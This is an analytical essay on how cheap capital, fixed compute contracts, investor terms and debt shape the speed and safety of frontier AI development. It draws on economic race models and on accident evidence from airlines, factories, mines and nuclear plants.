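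During a pause in training, a developer can use some of the freed chips to run finished models for customers. If training uses 40% of the capacity in the illustration, a two-week pause frees $1.5 billion worth. A developer that is short of capacity can use much of that. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is about $760 million every two weeks. If the freed chips replaced those rentals, the pause would waste only about half of the $1.5 billion, and less if customers wanted more than Anthropic could previously supply. The savings would be smaller in practice, since engineers need time to move chips to new work and Anthropic may not be able to end even short rentals within two weeks.

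Withdrawing a model from customers would cost more. At October's pace, Anthropic's customers pay about $222 million a day, so stopping all service for two weeks would lose the company $3.1 billion in revenue while it still had to pay for computing.

The larger cost of a training pause is delay. By the same discounting that put the cost of a three-month delay at $27 billion for a company worth $965 billion, a two-week delay would cost about $4.2 billion, and the loss could be much larger if a rival took the lead. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, though some observers blame a seasonal dip in demand. If Mowshowitz is right, a developer can lose a good part of its growth within one quarter of falling behind.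 Because its bills are fixed, it then has more reason to fear losing its lead than leaving chips idle for two weeks. Fixed bills don't make a pause impossible, since OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 despite having a much larger funding gap.

### How investors' terms changed OpenAI

Investors who buy shares can also set conditions that change how a company works. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and from 2019 it raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't become a more conventional for-profit company within two years. In March 2025 it agreed to a round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. SoftBank said it could cut the investment to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

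OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on profits. The restructuring made it easier for OpenAI to raise share capital, which has no repayment date, but the same settlement also added one of its largest fixed commitments. OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, about a third of the contracts AIStockWire counts.

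SoftBank's condition and the date of the restructuring are documented, but the causal link between them is inferred. The inference is reasonable, since OpenAI stood to lose billions of dollars by missing the deadline. But OpenAI's managers also wanted the change, and had published a plan for it before the SoftBank deal. Investors didn't get everything the plan would have given them. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the part that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The conditions that became public concerned the company's legal form and didn't cover how long it should test its models.

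### What the companies have done to earn more

Kahn reports that Anthropic increasingly offers business customers lower prices if they sign non-cancellable multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. These contracts are its clearest commercial response to its own commitments. They pass part of the risk on to customers, who owe the money whether or not they use the models.

Anthropic also raised its prices in the spring of 2026, when demand was high and computing costs were soaring. The Information cites an estimate that some customers' bills could double or triple. The increase is weaker evidence of pressure from commitments, because any company with more customers than it can serve has a reason to charge more. A developer with too much capacity would be more likely to cut prices to fill it.

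Altman called ads a "last resort" in 2024, but OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Its need for cash is an obvious explanation. Another is that most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and advertising is the usual way to earn money from such users. In the same month, Anthropic said that its AI model, Claude, would stay free of ads. Business customers who pay by use brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so it had less to gain from advertising. The two companies had similar commitments but made opposite choices, which suggests that their customers influenced the decision at least as much as their commitments did.

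The evidence that fixed payments lead to earlier model releases is indirect. A developer whose growth slows when its models fall behind has a reason to release the next one sooner, and fixed payments strengthen that reason. But competition alone could hurry a developer with no such payments just as much. To separate the two effects, researchers would need internal records of what managers discussed when setting release dates, or a comparison of developers with similar models and very different fixed payments, and neither is public.

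### How revenue can make a developer freer

Revenue can also protect a developer from its investors. A company that covers its costs from revenue can refuse a funding round whose terms it dislikes. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing, so it needed outside money to keep operating. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue on computing, according to Zinner. More than 11,900 customers now spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and no single one of them can easily demand a change in its legal structure, as the investor SoftBank did of OpenAI.

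Anthropic has limited its shareholders' power in other ways. Its S-1 describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake that can choose a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' returns against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. These rules could help managers who want to delay a model resist shareholders who object. They don't protect Anthropic from its take-or-pay contracts, under which its suppliers Google and Amazon can demand minimum payments however the board votes.

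Business customers may also push a developer toward more careful work. A bank that uses an AI model to write software wants it to follow instructions, protect confidential data and avoid inventing results. The bank can switch to another developer if the model fails, so a developer that needs sales has a reason to test for those faults. But the bank would bear only a small part of the harm if the same model helped a stranger build a weapon or attack a power grid. Revenue from customers therefore gives developers more reason to test for everyday faults than for rare disasters.

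## Does cheaper capital make a race faster and less safe?

Cheaper capital reaches a developer's rivals too, so its effect on one company depends partly on how the others respond. Economists have modeled such races since the late 1970s, at first between firms seeking a patent and more recently between AI developers. They disagree about whether cheaper capital speeds up a race, and much of the disagreement comes from whether the labs in their models have to pay for their own research.

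### A race for a single prize

Tom Lee and Louis Wilde published one of the early patent-race models in 1980. In a race of this kind, each of n labs chooses h, its chance of success per year, and pays a running cost c(h) until somebody wins. The winner takes a prize worth V. If investors require a yearly return of r, a lab's expected payoff is

payoff = (hV − c(h)) / (r + H)

where H is the sum of all the labs' chances. The top line is what the lab expects to win in a year, minus what it spends. The bottom line turns this yearly flow into a present value, because money loses value at the rate r and the flow stops, at the rate H, when someone wins.

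Each lab raises h until a little more effort no longer pays, taking its rivals' effort as given. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero gives

(V − c′(h)) × (r + H) = hV − c(h)

and dividing both sides by r + H gives

c′(h) = V − payoff

A lab that wins today gets the prize V but gives up its chance of winning later, so it gains V minus the value of still being in the race. It increases its spending until the marginal cost of effort equals that gain.

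Take two identical labs with c(h) = 500h², in billions of dollars. The condition becomes 1500h² + (1000r − V)h − rV = 0, which gives these results:

| Discount rate | Prize | Each lab's yearly chance | Value of staying in the race | Average wait for a winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 billion | 7.7% | $23.2 billion | 6.5 years |
| 10% | $100 billion | 8.2% | $18.4 billion | 6.1 years |
| 10% | $50 billion | 4.3% | $6.6 billion | 11.5 years |

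In the second row, the rate doubles while the prize stays the same, and the labs try harder. A higher rate makes a later win worth less, so a lab has less to lose by ending the race now. In the third row, the prize is a stream of $5 billion a year forever, worth $5 billion / r, so doubling the rate halves its value. The labs then cut their effort by more than 40%.

When the cost of capital rises, the fall in the prize's value usually outweighs the effect of impatience. In this example, a 6.6% fall is enough to cancel that effect, and doubling the rate takes 6.7% off a prize that pays the winner equal sums at the end of each of the next two years. Investors in frontier labs are counting on profits that last much longer than that, so a higher cost of capital should slow the race and a lower one should speed it up. But a lab has a reason to hurry if its own financing becomes expensive while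 the prize keeps its value, perhaps because a technology giant that can still borrow cheaply would buy the winner.

### New entrants

Lee and Wilde found that each firm tries harder when it has more rivals. In the example, with a 5% cost of capital, adding a third lab raises each lab's annual chance of success from 7.7% to 8.4%, and the combined chance from 15.4% to 25.2%.

Cheap capital can bring in that third lab. Suppose a lab has to spend $15 billion before it can compete, and the prize is again $5 billion a year. At a rate of 5%, a race among three is worth $16.1 billion to each, so the third lab joins. At 6%, it is worth only $12.5 billion, so two labs race and their combined chance is 13.2% a year. Three labs would have had a combined chance of 21.3% at the higher rate, so most of the slowdown comes from the third lab staying out. But if entry cost $17 billion, two labs would join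 at either rate. And a lab that has already spent its $15 billion has little reason to leave when rates rise by a point.

In this model no lab is ever ahead, because success depends only on current effort, and nothing goes wrong with what the winner builds.

### Leads and shortcuts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build AI in which each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

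Suppose two teams know each other's skill and one is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower, or cut its own safety to just below s − 0.2 and win, which is worth almost s − 0.2. The follower holds back only if s is no higher than 0.2 / e. With e at 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4 without being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead were 0.4, the leader could choose 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%.

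This model has no interest rate, but capital could still matter by changing the leader's advantage. Money that helps a follower catch up makes the leader take more risk, even if the follower never wins. More teams and more enmity between them can also increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill.

### Compute prices and the safety tax

Safety researchers use the term "safety tax" for the extra cost of an AI system that does what people intend, compared with an equally capable one that doesn't. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of computing capacity, which includes interest, affects safety when this tax exists.

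Each lab in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that a lab causes no disaster, so a value of 9 means nine-to-one odds, or a 10% chance of disaster. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance. The exponents α and β measure how well each kind of work scales with compute, and θ measures the safety tax, which is how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe.

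For identical labs, more expensive compute improves safety if and only if the safety tax, θ, is greater than α / β, because a lab that doubles both uses of compute multiplies its safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling lowers the odds of avoiding disaster from 9:1 to 6.4:1, which raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 13.6%. With no safety tax (θ = 0), the same doubling cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 7.3%.

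Interest rates have a much smaller effect than a doubling. When the cost of capital rises from 5.75% to 8.5%, computing capacity costs 12% more. If labs spend the same amount and divide it as before, the chance of disaster falls from 10% to 9.5% with θ at 2, and rises to 10.5% with no safety tax. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for the most dangerous failures. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. This is weak evidence of a modest tax, because harmlessness in ordinary conversation is a poor guide to whether a far more capable system would stay under control.

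When compute gets cheaper for only one lab, the effect on safety depends on the size of the subsidy. As that lab's price falls toward zero, the chance of a safe outcome rises toward 100%, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. Smaller subsidies make the outcome less safe unless the safety tax is low, because they intensify a race that the favored lab can still lose. Even subsidizing a lab that is somewhat more cautious than its rivals can make the outcome less safe, because the rivals cut back on safety to keep up.

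Real financing advantages resemble the small subsidies in the model. When Jensen and colleagues compare subsidies for different labs, the favored lab pays half price, but Broadcom's promise to Anthropic's lenders is worth a price cut of at most about 7%. The model's results come from solving many numerical cases rather than from a proof. It also assumes that labs choose only once, that none can enter or leave, and that the prize has a fixed size. If a lab earned more from a stronger AI model even without rivals, it might spend a large subsidy on speed.

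### Impatience and rivalry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates a lab's reasons to hurry. Three identical labs go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its compute to put into making models more capable. A slower pace gives safety research more time, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. Gan asks how much one month of delay must reduce that risk before a lab will accept it, and calls this amount the lab's hurdle:

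hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 1/2, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points. The shared hazard adds 0.50 points, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for leadership.

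A lab's cost of capital has little effect on how much it hurries when competition is this strong. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 12% a year raises the hurdle from 8.3% to 10.5%. Adding a fourth lab instead has about the same effect, raising it to 10.6%. If the labs followed a common rule on speed, competition and the shared hazard would no longer affect the hurdle, which would equal the discount rate. The same rise in the discount rate would then quadruple the hurdle. Patient capital would therefore do much more to keep the labs' common pace slow than it does to slow a race.

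The size of the contest term is partly an assumption. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe, then chooses the κ that makes labs race that hard. In a version with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the hurdle is only 1.7% a month. A discount rate of 12% a year would more than double that hurdle, to about 4% a month, if the contest stayed as strong.

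Impatience also favors racing in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a danger of disaster that can grow with the gap. They can race, or they can pace by advancing no faster than safety knowledge does. The paper reduces the danger along the racing path to a single number, the effective hazard. In one example, pacing can be an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) if the effective hazard is at least 0.5, and racing can be one if it is at most 1.

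At a discount rate of 3, measured in the model's own units of time rather than as a yearly interest rate, the effective hazard is 0.9. Either racing or pacing can then be an equilibrium, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Putting other rates into the model's formula gives an effective hazard of about 1.26 at a rate of 1.5, where racing is no longer an equilibrium, and about 0.33 at a rate of 10, where pacing is no longer one. The hazard is higher at lower rates because more patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers that come late in a race. If the danger were the same however far capabilities were ahead of safety, the discount rate would make no difference.

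Labs pay nothing for research in either model, so multiplying every prize in Gan's model by the same number changes nothing. The models therefore include the impatience effect in the second row of the worked race but not the discouragement effect in the third, which was much larger. They are good evidence that patient owners find it easier to hold back, but weak evidence that cheap capital slows an industry that has to buy its chips.

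### How many rivals can money support?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value.

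Below that number, a firm expects to gain from AGI on balance, so it has something to protect. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that extra resources can then improve safety because developers can spend more on both safety and capability. Above the critical number, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit them even if they stayed out. More money then adds to the danger. Cheap capital could therefore make three well-funded labs safer but also attract enough new labs to reverse the effect.

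Whether more rivals mean more danger depends on how a disaster happens. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players whose activity threatens everyone if it passes some unknown threshold. In its model, going from one player to two creates the danger, but adding more players makes everyone less reckless, possibly because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize and so less reason to gamble on it. The later paper seems closer to AI, because a developer that shifts compute to speed has less for safety, but nobody has tested either model against the behavior of real labs.

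### How people behave when a rival takes risks

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that paired participants recruited online as rival companies in a simplified race. In each round, both chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The winner received a prize worth £2 but could lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

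The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% groups, but they found none. A person's appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict Unsafe choices.

Later, unplanned analyses found that people copied their rivals. If a rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 1.8 times as high, which would turn an even chance into 65%. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a participant was ahead. That estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.11) in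 a version that ignored each person's first-round choice. After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, people in the lead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition contributed. It also didn't vary the cost of capital, and the risk fell only on the person taking it, whereas an AI disaster would harm others. Still, the experiment offers modest evidence that people copy their rivals, so if a lab that is short of money cuts its testing, better-funded rivals may cut theirs too.

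### Debt as a commitment to compete harder

James Brander and Tracy Lewis showed in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986) that debt can change how a company competes even if it never misses a payment. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a company owes so much that a bad year would bankrupt it, its shareholders get nothing in a bad year whichever plan the company chooses, so they prefer the plan that pays best in a good year.

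Suppose two firms sell the same product. On average, each unit earns 60 minus the firms' combined output, with an equal chance of earning 15 more or 15 less. A firm without debt plans for the average of 60, while a heavily indebted firm plans for 75. The profits below are expected totals before either firm pays its lenders.

| | Output of A | Output of B | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
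| Neither has debt | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Only A has debt | 30 | 15 | 450 | 225 |
| Both have debt | 25 | 25 | 250 | 250 |

Firm A gains by borrowing alone, because B sees that A will sell more and produces less itself. But if A has borrowed, B earns 250 with debt and 225 without it. So both firms borrow, produce more, and earn less than if neither had borrowed.

If AI labs compete on speed, and speed is most profitable when demand for AI is booming, debt should make them move faster. Long contracts for computing capacity have a similar effect, since a slump could wipe out the shareholders of a lab that can't cover its bills. The effect should be weaker at Anthropic, which has plenty of cash, than at OpenAI, which still depends on raising more.

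The direction of the effect depends on how firms compete. A firm that sets prices and plans only for years of high demand would charge more, which softens competition. Lenders may also foresee the problem and write limits into the loan, but backstops like Broadcom's give them less reason to care how a developer behaves.

### When cheap money buys safety

How a lab uses cheap capital matters as much as how cheap it is. A lab that keeps the money in cash can hold back a model it has doubts about, whereas one that signs long computing contracts has larger bills to pay.

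Cash may also let a developer wait and learn from its rivals' mistakes, which a lab with no cash and bills due next month can't do. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first. Releasing the system would reveal whether it is safe. If being first wins many customers, both firms may release too early. But when testing is imprecise and the firms' systems share the same faults, each may prefer to let the other go first, and sometimes neither releases a system that would have been worth trying.

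Cheap capital is therefore most likely to improve safety when it goes to a lab with a secure lead, leaves that lab with few fixed payments, and doesn't also fund close followers. Few of these conditions held in 2026, when several developers could raise tens of billions of dollars at the same time and signed long contracts for computing capacity. Because long-lived profits were at stake, cheap capital probably did more to speed up development than to make it safer.

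Making capital expensive again would not simply reverse this. If rates had been high from the start, fewer labs would have entered the race, and they would have signed smaller contracts. If rates rise after the boom, the labs are already in the race and have debts that give them an incentive to gamble.

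## What financial strain does to safety in other industries

Because shareholders' losses are capped, indebted firms may compete harder, and struggling ones may be tempted to gamble. Economists have described several other ways debt or a lack of money could make a company less careful. Airlines, factories, mines and nuclear plants have kept accident records for decades, so researchers can check whether this happens.

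### Why strain might make a company careless

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the incentive to gamble, known as risk-shifting, in 1976. Suppose a company has $80 million in cash and owes its lenders $100 million next year. If it keeps the cash, the lenders take all of it and the shareholders get nothing. But it could instead spend the cash on a project with a 20% chance of returning $200 million and an 80% chance of returning $20 million. The project returns $56 million on average, $24 million less than it costs. The shareholders keep $100 million if it succeeds, so the gamble is worth $20 million to them on average, while the lenders lose $44 million on average.

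Stewart Myers showed in 1977 that debt can also stop a company from making a good investment. Take a company that owes $100 million and has an even chance of being worth $150 million or $60 million next year. A repair costs $10 million and adds $15 million to the company's value in either case. If the company does badly, the lenders take the extra $15 million, so the shareholders gain only $7.5 million on average from a repair that costs them $10 million, and they skip it. This problem is known as underinvestment or debt overhang.

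A company can neglect safety even if it has no debt. In 1986 Steven Shavell analyzed the judgment-proof problem, which arises when a company doesn't have enough assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a $5 million precaution cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents $10 million of harm on average, so it is worth taking. But a company with $300 million can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it $3 million on average. Only a company with more than $500 million to lose would pay for it.

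A company may also run out of cash. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. They also mention an argument for the opposite effect, that debt forces managers to run a company well, and a well-run company may have fewer accidents.

### Airlines

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. It defined an accident as any event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft, and the average airline had 1.3 a year. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax) from the previous year, because the same year's margin could already reflect the cost of the accidents. The comparison also allowed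 for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected all airlines.

Rose found that an airline operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. (The 7.6 points are one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values are spread.) This main estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. But the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. That makes it less likely that the result is explained by some airlines having good managers who produced both profits and safety.

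The link was strongest at small airlines, where the same rise in margin went with about 16% to 21% fewer accidents. Rose found no clear link at the six largest airlines, which included American, Delta and United. There were too few accidents to rule out an equal effect at airlines of all sizes, but reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986 show the same difference. Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines had more money to fall back on.

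BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their targets. Each 10% gap between profits and target was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Rose tested for a steady rise or fall in accidents as profits grew, so she could have missed a peak near the target. If Madsen is right, managers may be most tempted to cut back on safety when small savings could decide whether they meet a target.

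*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) studied lost baggage and late flights. Airlines in financial distress had worse service and priced more aggressively, which suggests that they wanted revenue quickly. Service was better in bankruptcy than in distress. A US bankruptcy court can hold off creditors while a company reorganizes, so one explanation is that upcoming payments an airline can't make do more harm than a shortage of money itself. Bankrupt airlines may also fly fewer routes, which would make it easier to run on time. Late flights and lost bags are a weak guide to safety, since passengers notice them at once but can't see skipped maintenance.

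### Factories and product recalls

Cohn and Wardlaw used US government injury records from 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by 22 cents per dollar of assets (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, relative to the average. This effect is larger than earlier studies had found for safety inspections that ended in fines. Injuries were not linked to debt in later years, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the debt. Cash holdings and cash flow had no clear link to injuries once they compared each workplace with itself over time.

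To better test whether cash affects safety, they looked at three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. The table scales each result to a one-standard-deviation change in yearly cash flow, which is 14.6% of a company's assets.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Less certain when compared within the same industry |
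| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Those with large debts due in 2008 | 11.9% more with less cash | Injuries were already on a different path |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil producers, at their other businesses | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 workplaces, at 19 companies |

The actual cash changes in the first two cases were less than a third of that size, and the measured differences in injuries were only 2% to 3%. Each experiment has a weakness, but different flaws are unlikely to have produced the same result in three largely separate groups of companies. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt broke fewer safety rules, but its sample was small, and it counted violations, which can miss cuts that raise injury risk without breaking a rule.

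Lenders can also press companies directly to cut costs. Loan contracts often include covenants, promises such as keeping debt below a set multiple of earnings, and lenders gain more say over a company that breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries and illnesses become more common after a company breaks a covenant, and attributes the increase to lenders' pressure to cut costs.

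A rich company can put the same pressure on its own staff. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. BP was one of the world's most profitable companies at the time, but safety at a refinery depends on the refinery's budget.

Debt is also linked to unsafe products. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. Their tests include two events that reduced cash across whole industries, so badly run companies that borrow heavily are unlikely to be the only explanation. Recalls may understate the effect, because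 they happen only when someone finds a fault and acts on it, and companies short of money may be slower to admit faults.

### Nuclear plants under profit-seeking owners

From the late 1990s, US utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the rest over the same period, and found safety improved. The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer initiating events (unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction), and workers received less radiation. The plants also produced more electricity, which could have exposed them to more risk.

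Hausman suggests that the new owners were more careful because a running reactor was so profitable. Nuclear plants cost much less to run than the fossil-fuel plants they competed with, so a long shutdown after an accident would cost the owner a lot of profit. The old utilities could recover their costs through regulated prices and had less to lose from a shutdown.

The improvement is uncertain. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in this research. They found a much smaller effect on initiating events, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a published comment (2019). Neither side found that the sales made plants less safe.

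The new owners weren't short of money, so the study is better evidence about the profit motive than about financial strain. Hausman warns that the result may not hold for a plant about to close, whose owner has no future profits to protect. The result also depends on a regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. None of the study's measures directly captures the risk of a catastrophe.

### When business is too good

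Mining shows most clearly that too little money and too much demand can both cause harm. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used swings in world metal prices to study US mines. When prices rose, injury rates rose substantially and mines broke more safety rules. But changes that only gave mines more cash reduced injuries.

Higher metal prices make it more expensive for a mine to stop work for repairs. Suppose a mine produces 1,000 tonnes of metal a day at a running cost of $7,000 a tonne. At a price of $8,000 a tonne, closing for a day costs $1 million in lost profit. At $10,000 it costs $3 million, so a 25% rise in the price triples the lost profit. The higher price also brings in more cash to pay for repairs, but the mining results suggest that the temptation to keep working usually outweighs this.

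Optimistic investors can also make companies less honest. *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions* (Wang, Winton and Yu, 2010) examined US companies that went public between 1995 and 2005. Fraud became more likely as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less likely when they were extremely optimistic. "If investors are really optimistic, there's no need to commit fraud," Winton told the Carlson School of Management in *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism*.

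An earlier model, in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (Povel, Singh and Winton, 2007), explains the pattern. Investors in the model can pay to check a company's reports. In bad times they check even companies with good results, so faking results is risky. In fairly good times they trust good results and check only doubtful ones, so a weak company gains by faking. At the height of a boom they fund even weak companies, which then have little need to fake. The model also explains why fraud peaks late in a boom and is discovered in the bust that follows. These studies concern financial reports, but investors and the public also rely on companies' safety reports, which are often harder to check.

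### Which findings carry over to AI

The link between scarce cash and accidents applies least to the best-funded labs. Anthropic has enough cash to cover its computing bills for years, and Rose found no clear link at the largest airlines. The link applies better to smaller developers, or to a large one that could no longer raise money. OpenAI is in between, since its plans depend on further funding. Even a rich lab gives its safety team a limited budget and has release dates to meet, so the BP case and Madsen's result may apply to it when the cash-flow results don't.

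The mining result fits frontier AI better. Demand has been growing fast, and each week of extra testing delays revenue from a new model. A developer with plenty of cash can afford the testing but has a strong reason to cut it short. The comparison is imperfect because part of the harm in mines may come from tired workers on longer shifts, while an AI developer's main risk is releasing a model too early.

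AI developers may have less reason than airlines or factories to prevent harm, because more of it can affect people who are neither their workers nor their customers. Workers in dangerous jobs can ask for higher pay, and passengers can choose another airline. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each workplace injury reduces a company's value by about $99,000, though they warn that the figure depends on many assumptions. Outsiders harmed by an AI model can make the developer pay mainly through the courts, and only up to what the developer owns.

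In a large enough disaster, any developer would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm it caused. Suppose a precaution lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in a thousand. That precaution is worth $10 billion to the world, but at most $1 billion to the owners of a $1 trillion company, and at most $500 million if the company's value falls by half. Cheap capital could therefore encourage some caution, because it raises the value of future profits and gives owners more to lose. Higher interest rates would have the opposite effect, as approaching closure might at a nuclear plant. But even at very high valuations, owners could lose only a small fraction of what a catastrophe would cost everyone else.

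Compulsory insurance is one remedy. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports that the Price-Anderson Act required US nuclear plants to maintain about $660 million of liability cover. Insurance makes more money available to victims, but it makes a company more careful only if insurers charge careful companies less. Setting such prices would be difficult in AI because insurers have few past accidents from which to judge who is careful.

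The short record also makes it hard for researchers to test these ideas on AI. Rose had 726 records, one for each airline in each year, and the main estimate was still imprecise. Ten labs followed for five years would provide 50. If labs had accidents as often as those airlines did, the margin of error would be almost four times as wide, and only an effect about four times as large as the one Rose found would pass the usual statistical test. Counting minor incidents would give more data, but a lab that reports many may just be looking harder for them. Among the largest airlines in Rose's study, reported incidents increased with profits.

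The nuclear result is the least likely to hold for AI because it depends on a strong regulator. The regulator can shut down an unsafe reactor, so maintenance protects the owner's revenue. AI is regulated much less, and developers mostly decide for themselves whether to withdraw a faulty model. A developer that withdraws one immediately loses revenue that it might have kept by leaving the model in use.

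## Safety spending and safety commitments inside AI companies

Rose could compare airlines' profits with their accidents because airlines had to report both. Nobody can do the same for frontier labs, because they don't publish what they spend on safety. They record the cost of safety and capabilities staff together as research and development, and US accounting rules don't require companies to separate the two. To study what labs do with abundant money, researchers have to count safety staff and compare what the labs promised with what they later did.

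### How many people work on safety?

Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that investment in safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous digest of that Bloomberg column, gives Olson's count as about 373 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 staff. It also cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If the 373 include those people, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, which seems low given that each runs several safety teams.

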